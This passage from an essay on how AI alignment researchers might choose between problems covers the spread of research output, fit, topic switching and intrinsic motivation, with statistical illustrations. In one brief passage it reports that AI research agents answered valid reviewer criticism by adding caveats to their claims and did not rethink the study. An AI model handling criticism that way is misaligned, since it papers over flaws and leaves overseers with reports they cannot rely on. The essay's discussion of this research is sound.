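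Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more papers and 4.5% more citations, so a ten-point difference, almost a quarter of the scale, was associated with about 29% more papers and 55% more citations. The differences were much larger at the very top. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics programme.

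These results show that some of the inequality in research output is predictable years in advance. They are weaker evidence of how productive a person will be once in research, because part of the effect comes from who entered the field. Only about 22% of participants went on to a doctorate in mathematics, and high scorers were more likely to do so. Agarwal and Gaule also consider whether a high score itself helps, for example by raising a student's confidence or getting them into a better university.

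The same study shows how much circumstances matter. Participants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than participants from high-income countries with the same Olympiad score. The citation gap is as large as the one associated with a difference of about 19 points, nearly half the Olympiad scale.

### Institutions and teams

Researchers at famous universities publish more than researchers elsewhere, either because those universities hire better people or because they give people more help. Following people who move is one way to tell. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues (2022) of 78,000 American faculty in 25 disciplines. They matched 778 mid-career researchers in pairs, in which one moved to a department with more graduate students and postdoctoral researchers paid from outside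 funds, and the other moved to a department with fewer. Zhang and colleagues concluded that elite departments are more productive mainly because this extra labour allows larger research groups, and that differences in talent do not explain the gap.

This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of universities, but people don't move at random, and a well-funded department may recruit someone whose work is already improving. Part of the gain also reflects only whose name is on the papers. If ten students join a professor's group, the professor's publication list grows, but the students might have written similar papers in another group.

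*Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) compares American faculty who trained abroad with those who trained in the United States. Each year, the foreign-trained faculty published 1.13 more papers and 0.09 more papers in the top 1% by citations. When the comparison included only people of the same rank, in the same field, institution and year, the difference in top papers almost disappeared, but the difference in total papers fell by only 22%. Highly cited work is therefore closely tied to where people are employed, although this may be partly because the best-known institutions hire the people most likely to produce it.

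By contrast, *The European research elite* (2025) found that, across 11 countries, the characteristics of academics' institutions did little to predict which academics were highly productive. It interprets this as support for the "sacred spark" theory, which holds that some people have a much stronger inner drive to do research than others, wherever they work. But the study relied on academics' reported attitudes, behaviour and perceptions, and it did not follow people from one institution to another. The study of movers therefore deserves more weight on whether extra help raises a given person's output.

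Evidence from finance shows that colleagues, as well as money, can affect performance. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004) used data on research analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. According to its later journal version, star analysts who changed employers performed worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was largest for those who moved to weaker firms or moved alone. Stars who moved between equally capable firms performed worse for only two years, and those who moved to a better firm or took colleagues with them had no significant decline.

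Some decline is expected after any exceptional year, because exceptional years are partly due to luck. But this doesn't easily explain why analysts who moved with their colleagues kept up their performance while those who moved alone did not. This evidence comes from analysts, so the size of the effect may differ in research.

Unlike luck, circumstances are partly visible in advance. The researcher with two offers can ask each group how much computing power she would have, how much time a senior colleague would spend with her, and whether she would have engineers to help. She should include the answers in her estimate of what she would produce in each job. But these advantages belong to the job and don't show that she is suited to the problem. A job working on debate could be a poor choice at one group and a good one at another.

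### How much of the spread a forecast can see

A forecast always misses some of the differences between people, so predicted output is less unequal than actual output. A short calculation gives the shrinkage used earlier.

Suppose that log output follows a bell curve with spread σ, and that a person ends up z standard deviations above the middle. A forecast made beforehand placed the person s standard deviations above the middle of all forecasts. If the forecasts also follow a bell curve and correlate with log output at r, the best guess of z is r × s. The forecast is then

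forecast output = median × e^(rσs)

This is the formula for a log-normal distribution with rσ in place of σ, so forecasts of accuracy r have a spread of only rσ. Among people with the same forecast, output still has a spread of σ√(1 − r²). This remaining spread raises average output above the median by the same factor for everyone, so it doesn't affect the ratio between two people's forecasts.

For career citations among physicists, σ is 0.87. If r is 0.4, roughly the accuracy of the best hiring tests that 80,000 Hours lists, the forecast spread is about 0.35. Someone at the 99th percentile of forecasts can then expect 2.2 times the output of someone with a median forecast, whereas the same ratio for realised output is 7.5. The top 1% by forecast account for about 2.4% of expected output, whereas the top 1% by realised output account for 7% of the total. The remaining spread is 0.80, so it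 would be quite normal for someone to produce twice or half as much as forecast.

### From the 80th percentile to the 95th

80,000 Hours claims that in a field like scientific research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make a person's expected output "several times higher". It uses this to argue that a small improvement in fit may justify switching paths. The claim is easy to check because, for a log-normal distribution, the ratio depends only on the spread. The 80th percentile lies 0.84 standard deviations above the middle and the 95th lies 1.64 above it, so

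output at the 95th ÷ output at the 80th = e^(0.80 × spread)

For the 90th percentile, the 0.80 becomes 0.44.

| What the percentile describes | Spread | 80th to 90th | 80th to 95th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career citations, known perfectly | 0.87 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Q alone, known perfectly | 0.46 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| A forecast of career citations with r = 0.4 | 0.35 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

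Even if we knew career citations perfectly, moving to the 95th percentile would only double output, and moving to the 90th would raise it by about half. The figures for Q compare people who write the same number of papers. People with a high Q tend to write more, and if we allow for that, moving from the 80th to the 95th percentile of Q multiplies expected career citations by about 1.7. With a realistic forecast, the gain is about 30%.

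The spread would have to be about 1.4 for the 95th percentile to be three times the 80th. The spread of 1.69 among INSPEC authors gives a ratio of 3.9, but that group includes people who soon left research, and the ratio again assumes perfect knowledge. With r = 0.4, it falls to 1.7. The claim is therefore too strong for people who already have research training. 80,000 Hours warns in the same article that future output is probably less unequal than past data suggest.

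Moving from the 80th percentile to the 95th is also a sizable improvement in fit. In a group of 100, it means overtaking 15 of the 20 people who were ahead.

Suppose the researcher's forecasts put her at the 80th percentile for debate and the 95th for lie detection, and both fields have the same median and a spread of 0.87. With r = 0.4, she should expect to be about 1.3 times as productive on lie detection, which is not enough to favor it if debate matters twice as much. For her to expect to be twice as productive on lie detection, forecasts this accurate would have to put her at the median for debate and at about the 98th percentile for lie detection.

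## Estimating how your own output would differ between problems

Someone choosing between two problems needs to know how much their own output would differ between them. Figures on how much researchers differ from one another do not measure this.

### Splitting output into four parts

A simple model splits the logarithm of a person's output on a problem into four parts:

log output = general ability + yield of the problem + match effect + luck

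The yield is what a typical competent researcher gets out of a year on the problem, so it is the same for everyone. The match effect is positive if a person does better on the problem than you would expect from her general ability. Luck is the part of her result that nobody could have predicted.

To compare two problems, she subtracts one sum from the other. General ability cancels, and luck drops out of the forecast because its average is the same on both problems. This leaves

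forecast difference in log output = difference in yield + difference in match effect

If she measures output by the good it does, the yield is the importance of the problem. If she counts papers, the yield is how fast a typical researcher publishes on that problem, and she should keep it out of her estimate of fit. If everyone publishes twice as many papers a year on lie detection as on debate, she probably will too, but that doesn't show that lie detection suits her.

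In the model, a heavy tail across people is not enough to make fit important. Two research fields could both have a spread of 0.87. If all of the inequality in the first comes from general ability, the person at the 99th percentile produces 7.5 times the median on whatever problem she picks, so she should choose by importance alone. If all of it in the second comes from match effects, someone at the 99th percentile on one problem would probably be close to the median on another. She could lose most of her output by choosing on importance alone. Publication records from the two fields could look identical, because they show each person's output only on the problems that person chose.

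### Why a bad choice costs productive people more

General ability changes the absolute difference in value between two options but not the ratio. Suppose debate is twice as important as lie detection, and match effects multiply a person's output by 1.3 on lie detection and 0.7 on debate. Someone of typical general ability would do 1.3 units of good on lie detection and 1.4 on debate. Someone with six times the general ability would do 7.8 and 8.4. Debate is 8% better for both, but by choosing lie detection the first person would do 0.1 fewer units of good and the second 0.6 fewer.

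Unequal output therefore also gives the most productive people more reason to care about importance. If one of them picks a problem that matters half as much, the loss is several times larger than when a typical researcher does the same. The loss from a poor fit is larger for them too, so unequal output makes both fit and importance matter more without favouring either. An adviser with limited time should probably spend more of it on the choices of very productive people. Those people have no more reason than anyone else to deliberate longer, because a month of their own time is also worth more.

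The model assumes that general ability multiplies output equally on every problem. If very able people also learn new subjects faster, their match effects are smaller than other people's, and they can give importance more weight.

### How large match effects might be

Measuring match effects requires data on the same people in several settings, with a comparable measure of output in each. Schoolteachers meet these requirements better than researchers do, because they move between schools and their students take tests. Jackson (2013), in *Match Quality, Worker Productivity, and Worker Mobility*, estimated how much of a teacher's effect on student achievement was specific to the combination of teacher and school. The match accounted for about a quarter of what had looked like teacher quality, and it had two-thirds of the explanatory power of teacher quality. Match effects would make up roughly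 40% of the combined variance if "explanatory power" refers to variances, or 30% if it refers to standard deviations.

Teachers also became more effective after moving to a different school, as one would expect if people tend to leave jobs that suit them badly. But a school is more like an employer than a research problem, and part of the match may come from colleagues or the head teacher. Teaching also requires much the same skills from one school to another, while proving theorems requires different skills from training classifiers. Match effects in research could therefore be larger than in teaching, although researchers have usually ruled out the worst matches before they compare offers.

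An illustrative calculation shows what such figures would mean. Suppose that match effects make up a quarter of the variance of log output among trained researchers, and that the total spread is 0.87. A quarter of the variance is half of the spread, so the match effects have a spread of about 0.43. If a researcher considers five problems, the best match among them will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the middle. Her output on it, apart from differences in yield, would be

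e^(0.43 × 1.16) ≈ 1.7 times her output on a typical problem

The next table repeats the calculation for other shares. Its last column gives the chance that one of two problems suits someone at least twice as well as the other, when she knows only which suits her better.

| Match effects as a share of variance | Spread of match effects | Best of five, compared with a typical problem | Chance of at least a twofold gap between two problems |
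|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 1.4 times | 7% |
| 25% | 0.43 | 1.7 times | 26% |
| 40% | 0.55 | 1.9 times | 37% |

The researcher with two offers needs a gap of more than two to justify choosing lie detection. If she knew only that it suits her better, her estimate of the gap would probably be too small. But she also knows that she has published experiments and has not proved a theorem for years.

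Two of the assumptions overstate these gains. The calculation treats the match effects on the five problems as independent, but someone who is good at lie detection will often be good at designing evaluations too. If the match effects correlated at 0.5, the best of the five problems would yield only about 1.4 times as much as a typical one. The calculation also assumes that she can identify her best match in advance. If her forecasts of her match effects had an accuracy of 0.4, the problem that looked best to her would yield about 1.2 times as much as a typical one.

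### Scientists who change topic

There is much more data on scientists who change topic, but they chose to move. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each in one family of journals. They linked two of a physicist's papers if they shared a reference, and treated each cluster of linked papers as a topic. They calculated how often a physicist's next paper was on a different topic from the last.

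The tenth of physicists with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage of their careers. The tenth with the most papers switched less than average during roughly their first twelve years, and more than average after that.

This is weaker evidence than it looks for a newcomer staying with one topic. The comparison is between different people, so differences in general ability do not cancel out, and low output may cause switching instead of the reverse. Zeng and colleagues suggest that some young scientists switch often because they find a topic uninteresting or too difficult to make progress on. They also suggest that frequent switchers may get fewer citations because they look less like leaders in a field, which would reflect reputation more than productivity. Their measure also counts someone who alternates between two familiar topics for years as a frequent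 switcher, although that person does not have to learn a new topic.

Other studies disagree even about whether switching topics helps or hurts. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) reviews some research that links switching to fewer citations and a higher risk of failing to publish, and some that links it to rising citation counts and more novel work. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. A 2021 study described in *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) found larger increases in citation impact among researchers who made larger changes of direction. Comparing researchers with their own earlier records controls for general ability, so it is closer to the comparison that someone choosing a problem has to make. It does not control for how fruitful the new topic is, and people may switch mainly when they see a good opportunity.

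The same review describes a study of mathematicians before and after the collapse of the Soviet Union. Those who had published in several areas did better than those who had kept to one before the collapse, but worse afterwards. The value of specialising may therefore depend on what is happening in the field.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) compared machine learning researchers who kept to their established topics and methods during the rise of deep learning with those who adapted. Those who persisted published more papers both before and after the shift, but their work lost impact. The loss was close to zero in 2013–2015 and grew until 2022.

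In the four-part model, this penalty probably comes mostly from yield. Deep learning became a more productive subject for nearly everyone who entered it, while older methods became less productive. The people who moved may have been a worse match for the new work at first, which would help explain why they published less, but they may still have gained by moving. The study is a reason to be wary of relying on present skills for ten years in a field that changes this fast.

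Moves between whole disciplines look worse. Established scientists tend to have less impact when they move away from their earlier work, a pattern known as the pivot penalty. The usual explanation is that they leave behind their expertise, contacts and reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a similar penalty among doctoral applicants, who had not yet built up much of these. Programmes were less likely to admit those who wanted to change discipline. A recommendation letter from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage.

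Admission decisions reflect what other people expect of an applicant, and those people may be wrong. But the applicants who enrolled were less likely to graduate than students who had stayed in their discipline, and no more likely to achieve exceptional impact. If programmes set a higher bar for people changing discipline, those who cleared it should have been stronger than average, so it is more plausible that switching itself makes it harder to do well. But some of them may have left for reasons unrelated to ability, since people who have changed direction once may do so again.

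### What it takes to make scientists move

Scientists' decisions give some idea of how much they think they would lose by changing subject. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, sometimes holds grant competitions limited to a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these competitions to estimate how much funding it takes to make scientists change direction. It examined how scientists' decisions to apply depended on the money available and on how similar the competition's subject was to their previous work.

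Similarity mattered far more than money in scientists' decisions to apply. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity affected the chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to accept a 30% change in the content of their work, which is more than the $2–3 million the competitions typically offered in total.

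These sums measure willingness to switch topics, so they include dislike of the new subject as well as any expected loss of output. They are also research funds for people, most of whom run laboratories with staff and equipment chosen for the old topic. A researcher with two published papers has much less to give up. Myers also found that more productive scientists may pursue the targeted grants, and that this could more than offset the extra cost of redirecting them.

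He also compared scientists whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. This comparison is closer to an experiment than any in the studies of topic switching. The winners published more than the losers, and on subjects closer to the aims of the competition. Both effects faded after four to five years. Since the winners received money and a new direction together, the comparison does not show how the change of direction alone affected their output.

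### Learning costs and lasting mismatches

A newcomer may be slow on a problem because she is still learning the subject or because it will never suit her. The two can look the same at first but have very different effects over a career. Suppose, for illustration, that the researcher would work on debate at 30% of full speed in her first year and 70% in her second, and would eventually be as good at it as at lie detection. Or suppose she would work on debate at half speed for as long as she stayed.

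| Years spent on debate | Average speed with a learning cost | Average speed with a lasting mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% |

If debate is twice as important, she would do equal good on either problem over two years. Over five years, she would do 1.6 times as much good on debate if her output there were lower only while she learned the field. If debate were a lasting mismatch for her, she would do equal good on either problem however long she stayed.

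She couldn't tell which case she was in from her total output after two years, but she might be able to tell from her rate of improvement. In the first case, her speed more than doubles between the first year and the second. The length of the job also matters, because a one-year fellowship on debate would be mostly learning, which would be useful only if she continued afterwards or if it helped her with something else. If she thinks alignment research in the next two years will matter much more than later work, she should treat the time spent learning as a larger drawback.

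Most studies of switching do not separate the temporary effect of learning a new topic from the lasting loss in output. A paper written just after a switch reflects the full effect of learning, so a comparison based on such papers will overstate the lasting loss. Selection can lead to an understatement, because the scientists who switch are often those who expect to lose least. Someone whose manager transferred her against her judgement might do worse than the people in the data.

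### Trying several problems first

If match effects are large and hard to predict, trying several problems before settling on one should help. Research on hot streaks gives some support for this. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, analysed the papers of 20,040 scientists and the work of several thousand artists and film directors. They measured how widely each scientist's papers ranged across topics before and during a hot streak.

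Scientists tended to work on unusually varied topics before a hot streak, and to concentrate on few topics once it began. When a focused period followed a varied one, a hot streak was 19.2% more likely than usual to begin at the transition. Hot streaks were less likely than usual when scientists worked on varied topics without focusing afterwards, or focused without working on varied topics first. The chemist John Fenn worked on many subjects before concentrating on electrospray ionisation, which later won him a Nobel Prize.

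The pattern held when Liu and colleagues compared people with their own usual behaviour, so differences in general ability are unlikely to explain it. But cause and effect are unclear, because a scientist who finds a very promising idea will naturally write several papers about it, so the idea could cause both the focus and the success. Also, 19.2% is the increase in the chance that a hot streak begins, so the gain in expected output would be smaller. The evidence still reasonably supports trying a few short projects early on, as long as the person then commits to one of them.

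### When one missing skill is enough to fail

In the four-part model, strengths elsewhere can make up for a weakness. This doesn't hold when every step of a project has to succeed. If a result needs four steps and a researcher has an 80% chance of completing each, she finishes about 41% of her projects. If her chance at one step is only 10% and the other three stay at 80%, she finishes about 5%. This eightfold difference is far larger than a typical match effect in the calculations above.

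Such conditions can be severe. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose training methods for reducing known faults in language models, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each researcher had published on at least one of the faults studied. They had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

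Chen and colleagues scored each method on several tests of the same fault and took the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve the model on even one test. A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For three of the seven faults the researchers worked on, no human proposal met all the conditions and scored above zero.

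How much a missing skill matters depends on the problem. A set of evaluations that is nine-tenths finished is still useful to other people, but a proof at the same stage may be worth very little. Debate theory is therefore riskier than evaluation work for someone who is unsure of her mathematics. A collaborator can supply the missing skill, so a debate group with a strong theorist who needs an experimentalist could suit her well even if she never proves anything herself.

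She should check for such an obstacle before estimating finer differences in fit. For debate, she should ask whether she can prove new results of the required kind at all, perhaps after some months of study. If she can't, and nobody else on the team can, twice the importance will not make up for it.

### How AI agents change the comparison

AI agents can now supply some of the missing skills. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate funds for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would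 a conference submission.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the problems came from poor judgement. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of rethinking the study. So one missing skill ruined a project in which most of the other steps had succeeded. This is early evidence, because there were only two questions and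 the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. A further run on one of the questions, with a different model and different supporting software, had similar problems.

Agents did much better when they had a score to improve. In the study by Chen and colleagues, teams of five agents proposed training methods, tested them and built on one another's results. For all seven faults that people had worked on, the best agent method beat the best human proposal after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents because they could learn from repeated trials and their best result came from roughly 150 scored attempts.

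In a second part of the experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from the human researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups reached similar scores, so experience with a particular fault gave no measurable advantage in setting the agents' initial direction, at least where a good way to score results already existed. On problems like these, a specialist's ideas may soon be little more useful than a newcomer's, which would shrink match effects. Chen and colleagues expect people to contribute by choosing or building the tests and by refining the most promising methods.

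Agents probably reduce the time that someone changing problems must spend learning skills whose results are quick to check. A theorist who writes poor code can now get an experiment running without first spending a year on software. This also makes programming skill a weaker reason to choose a problem. Suppose the researcher would be twice as productive on lie detection as on debate, with a factor of 1.5 from programming and 1.33 from experimental judgement. If agents reduced the programming factor to 1.1, her overall advantage would fall to about 1.5, which would no longer make up for debate being twice as important.

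It is harder to say whether fit will then depend mostly on judgement, because nobody has measured how well research judgement carries over from one problem to another. If someone who is good at deciding which results to trust is equally good at it on every problem, judgement is part of general ability and cancels out when you compare problems. Fit would then matter less than it did before agents were available. If good judgement takes years of work on one problem, fit will continue to have a large effect on your output even when agents do all the coding.

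The second possibility seems more likely for problems without a reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vaguely defined tasks where people and agents can both miss systematic errors and wrongly conclude that a system is safe. Finding such errors probably takes detailed knowledge of the problem. Chen and colleagues cite scalable oversight, the area that includes debate, as an example of work that is hard to supervise. A proof about debate may be correct in every line and still depend on a false assumption about how human judges behave. For each job, the researcher should therefore ask whether she could recognise a convincing but wrong result as well as produce a right one.

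Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with newer models. A job may last several years, so she should give little weight to any advantage that depends on agents' judgement staying as poor as it was in mid-2026.

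## Allowing for interest and intrinsic motivation

Suppose the researcher with two offers enjoys running experiments and finds proofs tedious. If people do better work when they enjoy it, her enjoyment adds to her match effect for lie detection, and she needs to know by how much.

Intrinsic motivation is the desire to do a task because it is interesting or enjoyable, rather than for pay, praise or its consequences. A researcher who stays late because a strange result bothers her is intrinsically motivated, while one who stays late to meet a conference deadline mostly isn't. Researchers usually have both kinds of motive at once.

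Enjoyment could raise research output. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, argue that people take up enjoyable tasks more readily, put more effort into them and carry on for longer, even after any reward has stopped. Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, argue that motives may change how people use their working hours as well as how many they work. A scientist who likes intellectual challenge may pick harder and more significant projects, and may consider a wider range of solutions than someone worried about job security, who may keep to a few safe ones.

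On the lie-detection problem, for example, a curious researcher might spend an extra week finding out why a detector fails on one kind of lie. Her manager may never ask for this work, so a researcher who isn't curious about the failure will probably move on.

### Enjoyment and performance

Cerasoli and colleagues' meta-analysis pooled results from 183 samples, with 212,468 people in total, from schools, workplaces and physical activities such as sport. The correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance was 0.21, or 0.26 after correcting for unreliable measures.

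| Type of performance or setting | Samples | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 183 | 0.26 |
| Quality of work | 34 | 0.35 |
| Quantity of work | 78 | 0.26 |
| School | 125 | 0.26 |
| Workplace | 42 | 0.34 |
| Objective measures | 117 | 0.26 |
| Subjective ratings | 70 | 0.39 |

Some studies judged the quality of work against a standard, such as how creative it was, while others counted units, such as the number of problems solved. Cerasoli and colleagues had expected intrinsic motivation to be linked more strongly to quality than to quantity, because good work on a complex task takes more personal investment. When they combined their results with an earlier meta-analysis of financial incentives, intrinsic motivation predicted quality much better than incentives did (standardised weights of 0.35 and 0.06), but incentives were the better predictor of quantity (0.24 and 0.33). Alignment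 researchers can rarely make up for poor judgement by writing more papers, so the result for quality seems more relevant to them.

The higher figures may partly reflect how the studies measured performance. Supervisors may rate enthusiastic people's work more generously, and people who enjoy a task may overrate their own work. With objective measures, the correlation is only 0.26. That figure comes mostly from education, since school samples supplied about 93% of the people in the meta-analysis and a single sample supplied more than half.

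Cerasoli and colleagues conclude that people who enjoy a task would rarely perform poorly at it. The correlation of 0.26 between motivation and performance is too weak to support this. If both follow bell curves, about 42% of people with above-average motivation perform below average.

How people are paid may also matter. Intrinsic motivation correlated with performance at 0.30 when rewards depended directly on performance, and at 0.45 when the connection was loose. A researcher on a fixed salary is closer to the loose case. But the 0.45 comes from only eight samples, and their results varied so much that the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.77.

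### Motives and patents

Sauermann and Cohen studied people whose work is much closer to alignment research. They used surveys of 1,707 scientists and engineers with doctorates who worked in research and development at companies in the United States. In 2001, respondents rated how important each of seven job benefits was to them, on a scale from 1 to 4. In 2003, they reported how many US patent applications had named them as an inventor over the previous five years. The average was 3.7 applications, and 40% of respondents had none.

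Sauermann and Cohen averaged scientists' ratings of intellectual challenge and independence, the two benefits closest to intrinsic motivation. Scientists who scored one standard deviation higher on this average had 19% more patent applications, after adjustments for field, experience, industry, type of research and the quality of their doctoral programme.

Scientists one standard deviation higher in their desire for salary had 15.9% more patent applications, so wanting money was linked to inventing almost as strongly as wanting a challenge was. Sauermann and Cohen also compared people within the same company, using the 1,163 whose employer had at least two people in the survey. In that comparison, the figure for salary roughly halved, from about 20% to 10%, while the figure for challenge and independence fell only from about 28% to 23%.

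Even with an average difference of 19%, individual output is very hard to predict. The simple correlations between patent applications and the two motives were only 0.05 and 0.06. A few very productive people account for a good part of the difference, which fell to about 12% when Sauermann and Cohen left out the 2.3% with more than 20 applications. The survey was also poor at separating keen scientists from very keen ones, because the average rating for intellectual challenge was already 3.75 out of 4.

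Working hours explained little of the link between motives and patents. The fitted curve predicted 87% more patent applications for someone working 59 hours a week than for someone working 40, but people whose desire for intellectual challenge was one standard deviation higher worked only about 35 minutes more a week. Adjusting for working hours or for attendance at professional meetings hardly changed the link. Sauermann and Cohen infer that motives mainly affect how people work, such as which projects they choose.

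Sauermann and Cohen (2008), in a working paper also called *What Makes Them Tick?*, found similar results in a larger dataset of over 11,000 industrial scientists and engineers. Those who rated intellectual challenge as very important worked longer hours and had more patent applications per hour, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Motivated to innovate*.

### Why estimates of interest match differ

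Interest match is how closely a person's measured interests resemble the content of a job. The usual tests sort people into six broad Holland types, such as "artistic" or "enterprising". In the table of hiring tests that 80,000 Hours reproduces, interest match has a correlation of 0.24 with job performance.

Psychologists used to think interests had less predictive value. In *Vocational interests don't seem so uninteresting after all*, Luděk Stehlík (2023) writes that he had treated interview questions about interests as a formality, partly because an influential 1998 review found that interests predicted little. He changed his mind after reading meta-analyses from 2017 and 2022.

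The estimates disagree partly because studies measure "interest" differently. Some score how much a person likes one kind of work, while others compare the person's whole profile of interests with the profile of the job. Someone who is keen on everything will score high on the first measure for any job, so it gives them little help in choosing between jobs. Association for Psychological Science's *Employee Interests Predict How They Will Perform on the Job* cites this difference in measurement as a likely reason earlier studies had mixed results.

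*Vocational Interests and Performance* (Nye, Su and colleagues, 2012) pooled 60 studies and about 568 correlations, and found that the match between person and job predicted performance better than interest scores alone. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2011) reached a different view of how useful the match is. Their meta-analysis, *Are you interested?*, found the strongest predictions in studies that combined several interests, either through a scale built for a particular job or by weighting the interests statistically. Statistical weighting may look better than it is, because weights that suit one sample tend to work less well in the next. *Interest congruence and performance*, a later paper, revisits both meta-analyses and notes that they disagreed about the match but both found interests useful for predicting performance.

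Statistical corrections also affect the figures. An employer can measure performance only among the people it hired, who are usually more alike than the people who applied. This lowers the correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?*, from SIOP, an association of organisational psychologists, describes the 2022 meta-analysis that Stehlík read. In that meta-analysis, Sackett and colleagues argued that psychologists had been making these adjustments too large for decades.

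None of these tests would help the researcher much. Six types are enough to distinguish a scientist from a salesperson, but lie detection and debate theory are both research jobs, so she would probably score nearly the same for each. She has to rely on her own sense of which work interests her more.

### What the correlations mean for output

The forecast formula for a log-normal distribution gives a rough idea of what such a correlation means for output. With a correlation of 0.24 and a spread of 0.87, the figure for physicists' career citations, one standard deviation more interest match multiplies expected output by

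e^(0.24 × 0.87) ≈ 1.2

| Correlation | One standard deviation more interest | Two standard deviations more | Difference needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (interest match) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.3 standard deviations |
| 0.26 (intrinsic motivation, objective measures) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 3.1 standard deviations |
| 0.35 (intrinsic motivation, quality) | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 standard deviations |

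These figures are only illustrative, because the formula assumes that interest predicts the logarithm of output as well as it predicts supervisors' ratings, the measure used in most studies of job performance. A person who produces five times as much as a colleague may be rated 5 where the colleague is rated 4. The 19% difference in patent applications is close to the first row, which is somewhat reassuring, but it reflects a general liking for challenge rather than a match with a particular job.

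A difference of 3.3 standard deviations is about the distance from the 5th percentile of interest to the 95th. Few people seriously considering two research problems will be that much more interested in one than the other, so interest alone will rarely justify giving up a problem that matters twice as much.

Interest could still decide a close case. If the researcher's skills make her 1.5 times as productive on lie detection as on debate, one standard deviation more interest in lie detection raises that ratio to about 1.8, and two raise it to about 2.3. Since debate is twice as important, only the two-standard-deviation difference would favor lie detection.

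She should avoid counting her interest twice. If the 1.5 comes from her record of past experiments, it already includes whatever her enjoyment contributed to them. A separate allowance for interest makes sense only if her skill estimate leaves enjoyment out, for example because it comes from a math test.

### Whether interest causes better work

The table treats the whole correlation as an effect of interest on output. Some of it probably reflects the effect of output on interest, because people tend to like what they do well. Cerasoli and colleagues accept this as a strong possibility. Experiments could settle the question, but only five of the studies they found had deliberately changed people's intrinsic motivation, which was too few to analyse.

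Sauermann and Cohen looked for signs that success changes motives and found no relationship between scientists' patent records and changes in their ratings of challenge or salary between 2001 and 2003. This is useful evidence, but two years is a short time for people who had held a doctorate for almost twelve years on average. Their tastes may have formed around early successes long before the first survey. Some of the patent applications were also filed before the 2001 ratings that were supposed to predict them.

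If only half of the 0.24 is an effect of interest on output, being two standard deviations more interested multiplies output by about 1.2 instead of 1.5. The researcher's ratio is then about 1.8 instead of 2.3, and debate becomes the better choice.

Another problem is that nearly all of this evidence compares different people. The motives in the patent study look like lasting traits, since 77% of the scientists gave intellectual challenge the same rating two years later. A researcher who loves a challenge will have that motive whichever problem she works on, so most of the benefit is part of her general ability effect, which cancels when she compares the two jobs.

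The research on interest match is more relevant, because a match depends on the job as well as the person. Nye and colleagues found that this match predicts performance better than general interest does, which is some of the best evidence that interest should affect the choice at all. A better study would follow the same researchers across several problems and record their interest before they began each one. It might find a stronger link between interest and performance than existing studies do, because differences in ability between people would no longer affect the comparison.

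### Interest that grows, and importance as a motive

A person's interest in a problem can change after she starts working on it. The researcher may find proofs tedious partly because she is out of practice. 80,000 Hours argues that people mostly build their abilities through years of practice. If enjoyment follows skill, she would like debate theory more after a year of working on it than she does now.

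Cerasoli and colleagues found that samples of older people reported more intrinsic motivation, with a correlation of 0.42 across studies. This would fit interest growing with experience, but the explanation may just as well be that adults have more choice about work than children have about school.

Believing that a problem is important can also motivate a researcher. If the thought that debate matters gets her through a dull month of algebra, its importance increases her productivity as well as the value of each result. She should count some of that motivation as part of her fit for debate.

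The patent study doesn't support this. It found no significant link between how much scientists cared about contributing to society and their patent applications, and the margin of error allows a difference of only about 10% in either direction for each standard deviation in how much they cared. This result may not apply to alignment research, though. A scientist who wants to help society has little reason to work harder on a company's patents unless she thinks the inventions will help, whereas someone who works on debate because she thinks it could make AI systems safer does have a reason to work harder.

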